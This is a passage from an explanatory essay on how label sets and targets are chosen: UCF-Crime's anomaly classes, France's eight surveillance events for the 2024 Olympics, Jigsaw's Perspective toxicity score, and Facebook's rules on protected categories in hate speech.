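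These limits excuse an imperfect target when no better one is available and the developer has checked it as far as the data allow. They are a much weaker excuse for the hospital software, because the health records already contained the number of active chronic conditions, and the researchers could retrain a model to predict it without new data. The manufacturer could fairly say that cost was the industry's standard choice and that its tests had shown no problem, but this defends its use of cost only until the disparity came to light.

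A developer can describe the target accurately even when practical limits restrict what it can predict. A company that can predict only cost, for example, can tell hospitals that its score ranks patients by expected spending. Balagopalan and colleagues similarly ask developers to disclose the questions that annotators answered and to warn users if a model trained on factual labels may judge violations poorly.

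Sometimes the stand-in is adequate but the goal is open to objection. Passi and Barocas describe universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university can split a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four smaller ones for richer students, whose remaining fees bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. Even if the university has all the data it needs and predicts the right quantity, a critic could object that financial aid should go to students who need it.

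A team can also decide not to build the model. One of the fifteen interviewees was developing a tool to flag clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease, and an early version predicted test results accurately. But only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results, and the tool was meant for everyone who came to the clinic. The team could not solve this problem and dropped the project. Guerdan and colleagues propose that teams set minimum standards for both validity and predictive performance before they start, so that they have grounds to abandon a model that accurately predicts the wrong thing.

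## Lists of events for video surveillance

A surveillance camera records people continuously, so developers who want software to report what happens must first divide behaviour into named events. The list of these names is called an action label set. It covers what people do, unlike the list of responses a language model may choose between, which covers what the system does. *Action recognition in real-world videos* (2020) describes a research collection called THUMOS-14, whose labels include brushing teeth and a golf swing.

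Each label implies a start, an end and usually someone who performs the action. A golf swing has all three, but many labels also depend on things a camera cannot record. Suppose a man stands outside a station for twenty minutes. An observer who thinks he is meeting a friend will say he is waiting, while one who sees no good reason for him to be there may say he is loitering, though his movements are the same. *Video Anomaly Detection for Smart Surveillance* (2020) covers the Street Scene dataset, whose 17 types of anomaly include loitering and jaywalking. A developer could replace "loitering" with "standing still for more than ten minutes", which doesn't require guessing motives. But someone would still have to choose the number of minutes, and the software would flag the man even if he were meeting a friend.

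### The thirteen anomalies of UCF-Crime

UCF-Crime is a dataset for training and testing software that looks for trouble in surveillance footage. *Video Anomaly Detection in 10 Years* (2024), a survey of the field, describes it as widely used, and researchers were still testing on it in 2026. The dataset contains 1,900 videos, 128 hours in total. Half are "normal" and the other half contain at least one of thirteen anomalies.

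| Videos per class | Classes |
|---|---|
| 150 | Road accident, robbery |
| 100 | Burglary, stealing |
| 50 | Abuse, arrest, arson, assault, explosion, fighting, shooting, shoplifting, vandalism |

Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) write in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* that they chose these events for their "significant impact on public safety". They don't explain how they compared impacts. The US Justice Department's National Institute of Justice funded the project, which may help explain the emphasis on crime, though nothing in the paper indicates that the agency chose the classes.

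In earlier datasets, "anomaly" mostly meant something unusual. In one, cyclists, skaters and wheelchair users on a walkway counted as anomalies, and in another, people running did. Sultani and colleagues considered such examples too simple or unrealistic and collected mostly harmful events instead, but kept the word "anomaly". A wheelchair may be rare on a particular path but harms nobody, while shoplifting is harmful but may happen daily in a large shop. The newer list is more useful to a security guard and fairer to wheelchair users. It also requires a larger value judgment, because counting can show which events are rare but not which harms matter enough to include.

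The strangest inclusion is "arrest", since the person making an arrest is usually a police officer doing their job. The dataset's main task puts all thirteen classes in a single group, so an officer who handcuffs a robber gets the same label as the robber. A reasonable defence is that arrests can turn violent and a supervisor may want to watch them, but the label does not separate an abusive arrest from a lawful one.

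The list has no class for a person who collapses, a lost child or a crush in a crowd, all of which affect public safety. Several of its classes depend on facts outside the picture. Shoplifting differs from absent-mindedly leaving without paying only in what the shopper intended, and whether a struggle is a fight or an assault may depend on what happened before the recording began. Two existing systems that the researchers tested named the thirteen events correctly 23.0% and 28.4% of the time. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to long, low-resolution videos and the variety within each class. Overlap between classes may also have contributed, since robbery, burglary, stealing and shoplifting are all ways of taking property, but the researchers did not test for this.

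Nobody defined "normal" directly. Ten trained annotators searched YouTube and LiveLeak for each type of anomaly, in several languages, and threw out pranks, edited clips and any video in which the anomaly was unclear. The team then gathered 950 videos without anomalies. To train the software, the researchers labelled each video only as a whole. The software cuts a video into 32 segments and gives each a score, f, and training pushes the scores towards this pattern:

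max f(segments of an anomalous video) > max f(segments of a normal video)

The software therefore has to learn which segment contains the crime from what appears in the first set of videos but not in the second. "Normal" is a residual category, and its content depends on which 950 videos the team collected. In one test the software raised a false alarm when people gathered in a street to watch a relay race. Sultani and colleagues acknowledge that anomalous behaviour is hard to define because people judge it differently.

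The test videos needed exact start and end points, so several annotators marked them and the researchers took the average. Suppose one annotator thinks a robbery begins when a man enters the shop, at 10 seconds, and another when he draws a gun, at 40 seconds. The official start is then 25 seconds, when he may only have been browsing. Researchers score software against such boundaries frame by frame. In *Weakly-Supervised Spatiotemporal Anomaly Detection* (2026), the correct score is one for every frame inside the interval and zero for every other frame. The team had also discarded unclear anomalies, so a good result is weak evidence of how well software handles the doubtful cases that a guard would most want help with.

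### France's eight events

France drew up a different kind of list for the 2024 Olympics. Article 10 of a law of 19 May 2023 let police forces and transport operators try out software on surveillance footage. They could use it only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The software could only detect, in real time, "predetermined events" that might present or reveal those risks. The government named eight in a decree of 28 August 2023:

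- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle going against the usual direction of travel
- a person or vehicle entering or present in a forbidden or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- too high a density of people
- the start of a fire

Most of these events are situations rather than crimes. An operator can report a dense crowd or a fallen person without accusing anyone or guessing at a motive, which is harder to do with "shoplifting".

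The law banned facial recognition, other biometric techniques and links to other databases. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. Because of how the list was worded, staff could use the software to find an abandoned bag but not to trace its owner.

According to the official evaluation, Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the government started from a national risk analysis by the Olympic intelligence centre, which ranked dangers by likelihood and consequences, to arrive at the list. The 25 bodies that contributed were specialised state services, operators of vital infrastructure, transport companies and the organisers of the Games. None represented the people being filmed. However, Parliament debated the law, and the data protection authority (CNIL) and the Conseil d'État,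 which advises the government on legislation, both gave opinions on the bill.

Opponents also challenged article 10 before France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2023), which upheld it. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the judges counted the restriction to events set by decree as one of the safeguards for privacy.

### What happened in the trial

The evaluation committee included members of parliament, independent experts and representatives of the users. The four organisations in the trial were the Paris police, the national railway (SNCF), the Paris transport operator (RATP) and the city of Cannes. The table shows the RATP's alerts during the Olympics.

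| Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts of practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zone | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Density of people | 305 | 41 | 1 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 2 |

Even when alerts were correct, few were useful, partly because staff were already at the scene and partly because an event can fit its definition without mattering. The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes "technical" false positives, where the software is wrong, from "operational" ones, where it correctly reports something of no interest, such as an authorised worker on the tracks.

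**Abandoned objects.** Each operator had to decide what "abandoned" meant. If the software reports any suitcase that appears alone for a minute, it may report one whose owner is standing next to it, just outside the picture. The SNCF treated an object as relevant if its contents were hidden or it was dangerous in itself, so a suitcase counted but a bucket did not. Of the SNCF's 270 alerts during the Olympics, 168 were wrong, 81 correctly detected cleaning or maintenance equipment, and 21 were for relevant objects. The software sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still, especially homeless people, as abandoned objects. The committee considered this worse than confusing luggage with furniture. Better detection should reduce such errors, but a homeless person's bags could still meet the definition whenever the owner walked away from them.

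Zones and directions were the most useful categories, because a railway can draw a line around its tracks and almost everyone agrees that passengers should stay behind it. The software still made mistakes with perspective, such as marking a person as on the rails when they were on the platform. The Paris police recorded 21 alerts for movement in the wrong direction during the Paralympics, none of them false, but a single step the wrong way could trigger an alert.

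The decree covered crowd density that was "too high", and operators chose the threshold. Many set it high, for example at more than ten people with over five per square metre, to avoid burdening staff with alerts. For this reason, Cannes recorded no excessive density during its film festival. The RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics. The software also had trouble distinguishing a rush from a group calmly walking the same way. A low number of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the software could recognise a dangerous crowd.

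**Weapons.** Only Cannes tested this category. At first the software reported outstretched arms and people scratching their noses as weapons, and missed some guns carried by police officers. Later it detected soldiers' guns, but also toy pistols. The one alert that sent officers to the scene was for an unsharpened sword that someone had won at a funfair.

**Fires and falls.** The software mistook car lights, illuminated signs and reflections for fires. It could not reliably distinguish people who had fallen from people who had chosen to lie down, and in Cannes it once reported a pavement as a person on the ground. Part of the problem is that the category specifies "after a fall", a cause the camera may not have recorded. The Paris police dropped the category before the operational phase.

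Operators rarely checked what the software missed, so the trial cannot show how many real events it would catch. The Paris police intervened once because of an alert and the SNCF four times during the two Games. The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the software had limited but real practical value, and noted that the exceptional police presence had left little for it to add. The Comité also found that the trial, as designed and carried out, did not infringe civil liberties.

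### The extension to 2030

The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. Parliament extended it to 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Olympics, and then passed a wider security law known as RIPOST. Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026) reports that the constitutional court struck out parts of the law before the government published it in the summer of 2026.

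*Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, reports that Article 50 continues the trial until 2030 and allows the software to be used around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, even when no concert or match is taking place. An authorisation can last three months, up from one, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat persists. A minister will decide which buildings qualify, and in early September nobody outside government knew which they were. These changes do not affect the eight events.

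A Sénat report found the results of the Olympic trial too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, although it favoured a longer trial. Supporters of the extension went further than the evidence allows when they argued, in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, that the trial had demonstrated the software's operational relevance.

### Closed lists as a safeguard

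The case for a closed list is that it stops officials from looking for whatever they like. CNIL's *Caméras augmentées sur la voie publique* (2024) gives the example of a town that wants its street cameras to detect people dumping rubbish, but may not do this without a law that authorises it. A published list also gives courts and critics something definite to examine, unlike a system that flags "suspicious" behaviour.

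La Quadrature du Net objects that the lists of events grow. It calls the French approach a "strategy of small steps", in which each extension looks minor and the public never gets to debate the whole. Its briefing for members of parliament, La Quadrature du Net (2023), had already described legalising the technology one use at a time as a dead end and called for a ban. In that year's debate (Assemblée nationale, *Deuxième séance du mercredi 22 mars 2023*, 2023), an opponent complained that a measure presented as being for the Olympics would also cover festivals and concerts.

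The evaluation contains good evidence of pressure to add events. One RATP employee wanted the software to find unlicensed street vendors, and the company asked for it to detect fights. SNCF staff suggested adding property damage, violent acts and automatic searches for particular people. Adding fights, damage and violence would bring the French list much closer to UCF-Crime's. Paul Midy, a member of parliament, also tried to extend the approach to shops. His *Amendement N° CL28* (Midy, 2026) reused the phrase "predetermined events" for software meant to prevent theft, in a trial that would run until the end of 2031. A committee adopted that text in January, but negotiators from the two chambers later kept a similar proposal out of the RIPOST law.

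Both sides are partly right. The list bound the people using the software, since the RATP employee could not add street vendors to it. It binds the government less, because the law fixes the purpose and leaves the events to a decree. Ministers could therefore add an event that served the same purpose without a vote in Parliament.

A broadly worded event can also serve new purposes without any change to the list. During the Olympics, a marten damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes on three consecutive nights. Before they knew the cause, the Paris police considered using the forbidden-zone category to catch the culprit. The category would have worked, but protecting cables fell outside the strict purpose of the law and the paperwork would have taken too long, so officers identified the marten by watching the footage themselves.

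## Perspective's toxicity score

Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, became a standard research tool mainly by measuring the "toxicity" of a piece of writing. A website or researcher sends it text and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw launched the service in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in video gaming. The staff concluded that abuse stops people from speaking. They cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed.

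Jigsaw trained the main model on ratings from paid online workers, who placed comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. The score estimates how likely a reader is to find the text toxic, not how bad the text is. A mild insult that everyone recognises could score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss. Perspective also returns separate scores for severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats, but most researchers have kept only the toxicity score.

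### Two definitions of a toxic comment

Jigsaw tells users that a comment is toxic if it is both "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of the conversation. The annotators' instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, described a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion", so either condition was enough. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of the service's use in research, points out that the training labels therefore don't match the definition that users see.

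| | Likely to drive people away | Unlikely to drive people away |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | An insult to a newcomer: toxic under both | Friends swearing at each other: toxic only under the instructions |
| Not rude | A polite comment that gives away a film's ending: toxic only under the instructions | A polite question: toxic under neither |

On the hypothetical website with 100 comments, the public definition would cover the 10 threats and 20 insults. If annotators think swearing is rude, the instructions would also cover the 20 comments of friendly swearing, raising the number of toxic comments from 30 to 50.

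The difference may have been smaller in practice. Annotators don't always follow instructions literally, and without seeing the conversation they often could not have known that two people swearing were friends. Jigsaw may also have changed the wording. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a study by Google and Jigsaw staff, reports a definition for annotators that required both conditions. Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate how many labels the word "or" changed.

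### Whether toxic comments drive people away

Even the public definition assumes that rude comments tend to make people leave. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also hid posts and comments with a toxicity score above 0.3. This lasted six weeks and removed about 7% of what the group would have seen.

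Hiding toxic content cut the treatment group's time on Facebook by about 9% and the number of advertisements they saw there by 27%. If toxic content drove readers away, hiding it should have kept them on the sites for longer. The group spent more time on other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

People may keep reading things they dislike. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants, those who saw more toxic posts were more likely to open the comments. But there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one.

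The field experiment is good evidence against a general rule that toxic content makes people leave. Jigsaw originally worried that the targets of abuse would stop speaking, and the experiment is weaker evidence about that because most of the hidden posts were probably not aimed at the participants. The researchers identified toxic posts with Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on data Jigsaw had released, so their experiment relied on Jigsaw's labels.

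Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same comment can repel some readers and attract others, so its effect depends on the reader as well as the text. Taken literally, the public definition would exclude an insult that keeps everyone arguing, though many moderators would want to catch it.

### What researchers used the score for

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and sorted them by purpose.

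| Purpose | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing Perspective with other classifiers or with labelled test data | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |
| Criticising Perspective itself | 18 |

In 140 of these papers, researchers used Perspective as a measuring tool and did not study it. It was free, fast and available in 18 languages. It also became more useful as more people adopted it, because they could compare new results with old ones. Bowker and Star had described the same process in classifications of disease.

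Some researchers used the toxicity score to measure other constructs. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) argues that a toxicity classifier should be able to find uncivil posts, because studies of political speech associate incivility with rudeness and Jigsaw's definition mentions rudeness. The researchers used Detoxify, chose a cutoff of 0.82 after checking posts by hand, and counted 0.8% of American legislators' tweets as uncivil.

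Gervais, Dye and Chin tested this assumption in 2025 by comparing Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in congressional tweets. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the best F1 score they obtained at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged items that are correct, with recall (R), the share of true cases that the classifier catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

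A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. Suppose 100 tweets in a collection are uncivil. A classifier that flags 100 tweets and gets 33 of them right has a precision and recall of 0.33, and so an F1 of 0.33. A classifier that catches all 100 but also flags 400 civil tweets has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, which also gives an F1 of 0.33. Either classifier would be a poor basis for deciding which politicians are uncivil.

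*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) reports a similar failure with broadcast news. People saw clear differences in civility between three programmes, but Perspective could not reliably tell them apart. Its scores were especially noisy for speech that people considered civil or borderline. Jigsaw had trained the model on online comments, so the unfamiliar kind of text may have contributed to the failure, along with the difference between toxicity and incivility.

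Neither result shows that Perspective is bad at finding toxic comments. A politician can calmly accuse opponents of treason without using a rude word, and someone coding incivility may count that when someone coding toxicity may not. Perspective is better suited to the study by Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), who scored posts on X from the 2024 American election campaign, because they wanted to measure toxicity.

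### New scores for the same text

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Researchers give a language model the first part of each sentence as a prompt and use Perspective to score what the model writes next.

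The collection's creators had scored the prompts before September 2020, counting any score above 0.5 as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023. About 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. They report a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, although their counts of 21,744 before and 11,676 after give a fall of 46%.

The published definition did not change when these prompts stopped being classified as toxic. For a researcher using the scores, which prompts counted as toxic therefore depended more on the current model and the 0.5 cutoff than on the definition's wording.

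Perspective's retraining also changed model rankings. HELM, a public comparison of language models, had used Perspective to score text from 37 models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored that text, the main toxicity figure changed for 13 models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd (first is least toxic), although its answers were the same. A developer who compared a new model's score with an older model's published score could have reported progress that came entirely from the retraining.

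The retraining may well have corrected mistakes, and a classifier that never changes will miss new slurs. But Jigsaw gave users no way to keep using a particular version, so they could not tell whether scores had changed because the text was different or because the classifier was.

### Identity terms and African American English

In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores. The main cause was the training data. Words like "gay" appeared more often in toxic comments than in others, partly because people use them as insults, so the model learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity.

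To measure the problem, Dixon's team chose 51 identity terms and inserted them into sentence templates, some toxic and some not. They then added Wikipedia articles containing the terms to the training data as non-toxic examples, until each term was no more associated with toxicity than the data as a whole. Rieder and Skop report that the method worked well for the selected terms. They also note that the list covered ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability but not social class, so the fix depended on another choice of categories.

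The definition was not at fault here, because "I am a gay man" is not rude and a sensible annotator would not label it toxic. African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, is a harder case, because collecting more text in the dialect will not help if annotators misread it. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that Perspective was more likely to give high toxicity scores to comments in this dialect than to others. They also found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet in the dialect offensive if the researchers had first prompted them to think about the writer's dialect or race.

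The definition also contributes, because it does not specify who must find a comment rude. A word that is friendly between two speakers of a dialect may sound rude to an outsider, and an annotator who sees only the comment cannot tell who is speaking to whom. Drag queens who use slurs affectionately have the same problem. Goyal and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective was more likely to score harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. The instructions told annotators who thought such words rude to label the tweets toxic, even if nobody would leave the conversation.

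Goyal and colleagues kept the definition fixed and tested how much the ratings depend on who the annotators are. They recruited three groups of Americans: African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators, and a control group who were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 comments. For each of the first two groups, the table shows how often its average rating of a comment differed from the control group's by at least one point.

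| Label | African American annotators (%) | LGBTQ annotators (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| Insult | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Identity attack | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Profanity | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Threat | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The disagreements went in both directions. Overall, LGBTQ annotators were slightly more likely than the control group to call a comment toxic, and African American annotators did not differ significantly from the control group. Replacing one group of annotators with another would therefore change many individual labels but barely change the total number of comments labeled toxic. Of the comments with large disagreements about toxicity, 71% mentioned African American or LGBTQ people, compared with about half of the comments on which the groups' averages matched.

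Narrow labels such as "threat" may look better than "toxicity" in the table partly because toxicity had a four-point scale and the others had three points, which made a one-point gap easier to reach for toxicity. Threats may also have been rare. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), a survey of 17,280 people, found some disagreement over 85% of comments. Even when participants all agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult.

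Nobody outside Jigsaw can work out how much each cause contributed to Perspective's errors on dialect. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were or fully describe the text they labelled.

### Filtering and grading with the same score

An error in a comment filter affects the people whose comments it removes. The same error can have wider effects when developers use the toxicity score both to choose a language model's training data and to test the finished model.

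Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmless comments that mention being gay and 1,000 that do not. The classifier wrongly flags 30% of the first group and 5% of the second. After the developer removes the flagged comments, 700 remain from the first group and 950 from the second, so the model is trained on fewer ordinary remarks by and about gay people.

The developer then compares two finished models, both of which write only harmless text. One mentions being gay in 10% of its answers and the other never does. If the classifier makes errors at the same rates as before, it will flag 7.5% of the first model's answers (10% × 30% + 90% × 5%) and 5% of the second's, so the model that never mentions being gay will look safer. Human readers would find nothing toxic in either model's answers, but a developer who relies on the score has no reason to ask them.

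These numbers are invented, but Perspective has been used in both ways. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind removed text from their training data if Perspective flagged it, and HELM used Perspective to grade models. They also describe researchers who used Perspective both to label training data and to test the systems trained on it. A system that copies Perspective's mistakes does well on such a test.

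Hartmann and colleagues have a strong argument for using an independent test, but they acknowledge that they have not measured how much errors grow over the whole process.

### Jigsaw's record

Much of the evidence against Perspective exists because Jigsaw was unusually open. Its own staff reported the problem with identity terms, then ran a public competition to reduce it. Jigsaw also released training data, technical papers and model cards (short documents describing how a model works and how well it performs). Rieder and Skop found a public card only for the English toxicity model in 2021, but say that Jigsaw disclosed far more than large platforms usually do. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than commercial tools that nobody can inspect.

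Jigsaw also released individual annotators' ratings for a large collection of news comments, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. These ratings let researchers distinguish a comment that everyone found mildly toxic from one that half the annotators found very toxic, which an average rating would not show.

Some of the worst uses went against Jigsaw's advice not to remove comments without human review or use scores to judge a person's character. Websites could choose their own score threshold, or use the threat score instead of the toxicity score. The Spanish newspaper El País used Perspective to warn people before they posted, so they could rephrase a comment or ignore a mistaken warning.

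Perspective also performed better than many alternatives. Hartmann and colleagues cite tests on real social media posts in which it detected hate speech (which platforms such as Facebook define by lists of protected groups) better than academic models did, though still very poorly. One academic model, by Hanley and Durumeric (2025), beats Perspective on a standard set of news comments. But the labels in that set come from Jigsaw's own project, so the result shows that the newer model reproduces Jigsaw's labels more closely, not that it identifies toxicity better.

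### The closure and the replacements

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced, that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. After the shutdown, researchers will not be able to score new text with Perspective or check most old results. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections, and they ask Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines.

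No single tool is replacing Perspective. Detoxify is free and anyone can keep a copy, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". OpenAI offers a free moderation service with 13 fixed categories, but it can change the underlying model without changing its name, so unannounced retraining could be a problem again.

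Other replacements let users write the definition. Guard models such as Llama Guard check text against a written policy, usually a list of hazards. Discourse makes software for online communities. On its support forum, it directs people who used its Perspective plug-in to a feature that runs a general language model and adapts to each community's needs. A forum for old friends could tell the model to allow swearing, which would settle one of the cases on which Jigsaw's two definitions differed.

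Researchers can also directly measure the construct they want. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to score politicians' tweets for incivility from 0 to 3. The researchers used a fixed version of the model and published the full instructions, so readers can see each choice and object to it. The instructions count policy criticism as civil, but not insults or attacks on an opponent's legitimacy. One possible objection is that they give a score of 0 to any tweet whose meaning is unclear, which may favour politicians who insinuate over those who insult openly.

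## Facebook's protected categories

Unlike Perspective's rudeness scores, Facebook's hate speech rules depend partly on whom a comment targets, so the company needs a list of protected traits. It also needs a rule for groups defined by more than one trait, such as black children, and that rule can affect more people than any single trait on the list.

Facebook opened in 2004 without a hate speech rule and added one in 2005, according to The Future of Free Speech (2023). In 2008 its reviewers still worked from a single page that ended "Take down anything else that makes you feel uncomfortable". By 2013 Dave Willner, who led the content policy team, had overseen a 15,000-word rulebook, which the company kept secret.

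### The rule for combined groups

*Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017), a ProPublica investigation, described leaked documents that Facebook used to train its reviewers. One slide had a question about which of three groups the rules protected: female drivers, black children or white men. The correct answer was white men.

The documents listed eight protected categories: race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. Reviewers deleted slurs, curses, calls for violence and several other kinds of attack as hate speech only if every trait that defined the target was on the list.

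| Target | First trait on the list? | Second trait on the list? | Every trait on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race: yes | Sex: yes | Yes, so delete the attack |
| Black children | Race: yes | Age: no | No, so allow it |
| Female drivers | Sex: yes | Driving: no | No, so allow it |

The same rule protected Black women and gay Muslims, so it did not favour only white men. Clay Higgins, a Republican congressman, called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, and reviewers left his post up because being radicalized was not a protected trait. But when the Black activist Didi Delgado wrote that all white people are racist, Facebook deleted the post and disabled her account for seven days.

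Facebook could have used the same list with a different rule, under which one protected trait is enough for an attack to count (T ∩ P is not empty). The next table applies both rules to the groups on the slide and to two others.

| Target | Every trait must be protected | One protected trait is enough |
|---|---|---|
| White men | Delete | Delete |
| Black children | Allow | Delete |
| Female drivers | Allow | Delete |
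| Radicalized Muslims | Allow | Delete |
| White supremacists | Allow | Delete |

The last row shows the main difficulty with the alternative rule. "White" is a racial term, so reviewers who applied that rule literally would have to delete curses aimed at white supremacists. They would also have to protect French politicians and Catholic bishops. According to a person familiar with the decision, Facebook chose the narrower rule because some subgroups, such as female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive and because its default was to allow speech.

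Suppose people attack one another over sixteen traits, of which eight are protected, as on Facebook's list, and eight are not, such as age, job and income. These make 120 possible pairs. Both traits are protected in 28 pairs, only one is protected in 64, and neither is in the other 28. Facebook's rule, which requires both traits to be protected, covers 28 pairs, and the alternative, which requires only one, covers 92. Adding age to the list under Facebook's rule would bring in only eight more pairs, while changing the rule would bring in 64. These numbers do not measure harm, because some pairs matter far more than others, but they show why a debate about which traits belong on the list can miss the larger decision about how to treat combinations of traits.

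Under Facebook's rule, a reviewer would also delete an insult to all black people but allow the same insult to black children alone. Anyone who knew the rule could get around it by adding an unprotected trait, such as age, to the insult.

### Partial protection for migrants

When large numbers of Syrians began arriving in Europe, Facebook made migrants a "quasi-protected" category, which protected them from some kinds of attack but not others.

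| Kind of attack | On a protected group, such as Muslims | On migrants |
|---|---|---|
| Call for violence | Delete | Delete |
| Dehumanising generalisation | Delete | Delete |
| Other degrading generalisation | Delete | Allow |
| Call for exclusion | Delete | Allow |

Under the rules in the documents, reviewers had to use grammar to separate dehumanising insults from merely degrading ones. A user could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth". In an earlier leak reported by Digital Trends, "migrants are dirty" was acceptable but "migrants are dirt" was not. The test is crude, but reviewers had only seconds for each post and could at least agree on whether a word was a noun.

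Treating calls for exclusion differently was easier to justify. Anyone who argues for closing a border is calling for migrants to be excluded, so full protection would have banned a common political position.

The rules were harder to apply when a politician combined migration with religion. During his 2016 campaign, Donald Trump proposed banning Muslim immigration to the United States. The documents indicate that his posts broke the rule against calls for excluding a protected group, but Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, ordered an exemption. Colorlines' *The 3 Quotes You Have to Read* reproduces a passage in which a person close to the decision suggests that reviewers could also have allowed the posts by treating "Muslim immigrants" as a subgroup, which the rule for combined groups left unprotected.

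### The argument over symmetry

Monika Bickert, then Facebook's head of global policy management, said the company wanted consistent standards for a worldwide community whose members disagree about what is acceptable. Separate national rules would also have disrupted conversations, which often include friends in different countries. If Facebook hid a post in one country, people there would see only part of the discussion.

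Treating all races and sexes alike also spared Facebook from deciding which groups were vulnerable. Hindus are a majority in India and a minority in Pakistan, so a rule that favoured minorities would need a different list for each country.

Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, objected that the approach would "protect the people who least need it". American law, by contrast, sometimes permits preferences that redress discrimination. An insult to white men and an insult to black women may use the same words, but the insult to black women can add to discrimination they already face in housing or at work.

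A rule meant to avoid taking sides can also favour one side. Facebook once banned praise for violent resistance to the occupation of an internationally recognised state. Willner explained that staff did not want to decide "who is a freedom fighter". The ban left governments free to defend an occupation, while their opponents risked having their posts deleted. Facebook later dropped the ban.

Bickert and Citron were both mainly arguing about symmetry, which is separate from the rule for combined groups. A rule that required only one protected trait would be just as symmetrical, since it would cover white children and male drivers too. Bickert's argument therefore supports giving white men the same protection as black women, but does not explain why black children had less. The one-trait rule would not have satisfied Citron, because it would still protect white men. The best defence of the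 rule for combined groups is that political arguments are often about people with both a protected trait and a public role, such as Russian soldiers.

Facebook considered departing from symmetry. At a policy meeting, it discussed whether to treat gender differently from other protected characteristics, and cited its own research on how people perceived the remark "boys are gross" (Facebook, 2018).

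Some outcomes that angered users were mistakes in applying the rules. ProPublica's *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules* reports that Facebook, when asked about 49 disputed decisions, admitted its reviewers had been wrong in 22. Readers had chosen the posts because they thought the decisions were wrong, so this is not an estimate of the overall error rate. Facebook defended the outcome in 19 other cases. For example, it had allowed a picture that mocked a black man with racial stereotypes about food, because neither the image nor the caption contained a specific attack on a protected group.

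### Later changes to the rule

After the 2017 investigation, Facebook added age to its list of protected categories, so the rule then protected black children. ProPublica noted that users could still attack poor children or Indian taxi drivers.

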